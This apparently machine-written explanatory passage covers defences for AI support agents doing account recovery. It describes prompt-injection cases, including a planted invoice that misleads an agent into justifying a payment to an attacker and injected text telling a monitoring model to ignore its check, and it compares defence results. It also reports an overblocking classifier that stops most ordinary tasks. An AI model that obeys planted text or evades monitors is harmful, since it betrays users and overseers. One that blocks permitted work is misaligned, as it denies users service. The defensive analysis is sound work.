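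A second proof makes a far greater difference. If the attacker also had to guess a six-digit code sent to a trusted contact, under the same limit of ten guesses a day, he could expect one success in 100,000 days. But anyone can use up Ana's ten guesses and block her recovery, so sending her to support staff after the tenth failure is better than refusing her outright.

**Human approval.** Approvers often see only what the agent tells them. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* relays a scenario in which a finance manager approves a payment to an attacker because the agent, misled by a planted invoice, gives a convincing explanation. The software should fill in the approval screen directly with the account, the amount and the recorded proofs. The request must also reach the approver by a route the attacker doesn't control. Costello's attack on ServiceNow exploited the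 lack of such a route.

The member of staff in step 7 can also be deceived, so she should have to use the same program as the agent. It might let her record that Ana showed her passport in a shop, but not cancel the warnings or the delay. IDPro notes that in-person identity checks don't eliminate fraud, but are much harder to attack on a large scale than an online service. Records help a company reconstruct what happened afterwards. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that logs each permission decision for this purpose, but claims no formal guarantee of safety.

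### Measured results

Most published defences against prompt injection are soft boundaries. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines soft and hard boundaries. A second model, called the visor, examines every tool call before it runs. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match that request. If a call fails a check, the visor returns an explanation of the problem and the agent gets one chance to propose another call.

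The visor reads the company's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier calls. It never receives the emails or web pages that the agent has read, so text planted there can't reach it directly. This restriction is strictly enforced, but the visor can still make errors of judgement.

Ying and colleagues report that AgentVisor cut the attack success rate to 0.65%, with an average loss of usefulness of 1.45%. The usefulness figure matches GPT-4o's results without an attack, where the agent completed 2.9 percentage points fewer tasks on one test set and the same number on the other. The table shows GPT-4o's results on simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks under the most successful indirect attack.

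| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 57.7% | 45.1% |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request after the outside text) | 90.0% | 58.2% | 17.6% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 62.5% | 61.0% | 0.3% |
| DeBERTa (a classifier that stops the task) | 40.0% | 19.8% | 3.6% |
| MELON (repeats the task without the user's request and compares the tool calls) | 82.5% | 35.4% | 1.0% |
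| AgentVisor | 85.0% | 63.8% | 0.7% |

Spotlighting stopped slightly more attacks than AgentVisor, but with it the agent failed more than a third of its ordinary tasks. With the DeBERTa classifier, the agent failed 60% of them, and a support desk with that failure rate would soon have to switch the classifier off.

Under indirect attack, an agent using AgentVisor completed 66.7% of users' tasks when it could correct a blocked call, but 13.3% when the visor only blocked calls. However, the software runs the corrected call without checking it again. Further rounds of checking took longer and didn't lower the attack success rate in the test, but a company should still check a corrected call before letting it reset a password. The visor also raised the average time for an ordinary task in the indirect tests from 6.5 to 9.1 seconds.

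Low rates mean little if attackers haven't had a chance to adapt, as the SEA benchmark's results for safety prompts showed when attackers added prompt injection. Ying and colleagues tested one adaptation, in which the injected text told the visor to ignore its security check. It never succeeded. They didn't test attacks that a program refines automatically, arguing that these are expensive and transfer poorly. Neither test set includes a caller who lies about his identity, so the 0.65% doesn't cover a stranger who claims to be Ana.

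Two of the systems described earlier leave the decision to fixed rules.

| Defence | What decides | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on honest use | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVisor | A second model | 0.65% | 1.45% average loss | In one narrow test |
| AgentCap | The company's rules, in code | None with GPT-5.4 on two test sets | No legitimate operation blocked in separate controlled scenarios | Not on the two test sets |
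| ScopeGate | The company's rules, in code | 0 of 48 prepared calls and 0 of 29 adaptive ones | 0 of 10 ordinary calls refused | Yes, one model over 40 rounds |

In ScopeGate's adaptive test, the attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again. Zero successful attacks against fixed rules is more reassuring than a near-zero number against a model, because rewording a request doesn't change the account number in it. But the rules can be wrong. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say that AgentCap can't compensate for a policy that allows too much or trusts the wrong source. They also ran each test only once.

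There is less evidence on how ScopeGate handles honest use. Its test had ten ordinary calls, and a program that wrongly refused one such call in four would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

### Owners who cannot get back in

The procedure that stops the stranger also stops Ana if she has lost both her phone and her printed code. There seem to be no published figures on the share of real owners that strict account recovery turns away. Meta claims a 30% improvement but gives no starting rate, and company records show little about owners who give up.

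An invented example shows why the figures would be needed. A service receives 10,000 recovery requests a month, 100 of them from attackers. A loose procedure refuses 5% of owners and admits 20% of attackers, while a strict one refuses 15% and admits 2%.

| Procedure | Owners refused | Attackers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 495 | 20 |
| Strict | 1,485 | 2 |

The strict procedure prevents 18 takeovers and shuts out 990 more owners, or 55 for each takeover prevented. It is worth having if a takeover does more than 55 times as much harm as a lockout. That may well be true of a bank account, but probably not of an account that holds only a shopping list. However, the number of attackers will rise above 100 once they hear of a loose procedure. With 1,000 attackers and the same number of owners, the strict procedure would shut out only 5.5 more owners for each takeover prevented.

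A company can accept more risk where it can limit the loss. A shop might let its agent refund up to $20 without approval, but it would also need to cap the daily total, because a model can call the same tool many times. Account recovery losses can't be limited this way, because an intruder who gets in has access to everything in the account.

Suspending an account can also require less proof than changing it. NIST asks for only one proof from an owner who reports a lost phone or key, because it judges that leaving a compromised login method active usually does more harm than disabling one by mistake. A support agent could therefore suspend Ana's account on weaker evidence than it would need to change her email address. Malicious callers could use this to lock people out, so an owner who can still log in needs a quick way to lift the suspension.

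Preparation reduces the number of hard cases. NIST says organisations should encourage people to keep at least two separate ways to log in. It also lets codes sent to a trusted friend stay valid for an extra 24 hours, so the friend has time to pass them on. These measures cost a shop very little, but they are least helpful to people who own one phone, have no printer and would rather not involve a friend. If they lose the phone, they depend on the company continuing to pay for the trained member of staff in step 7.
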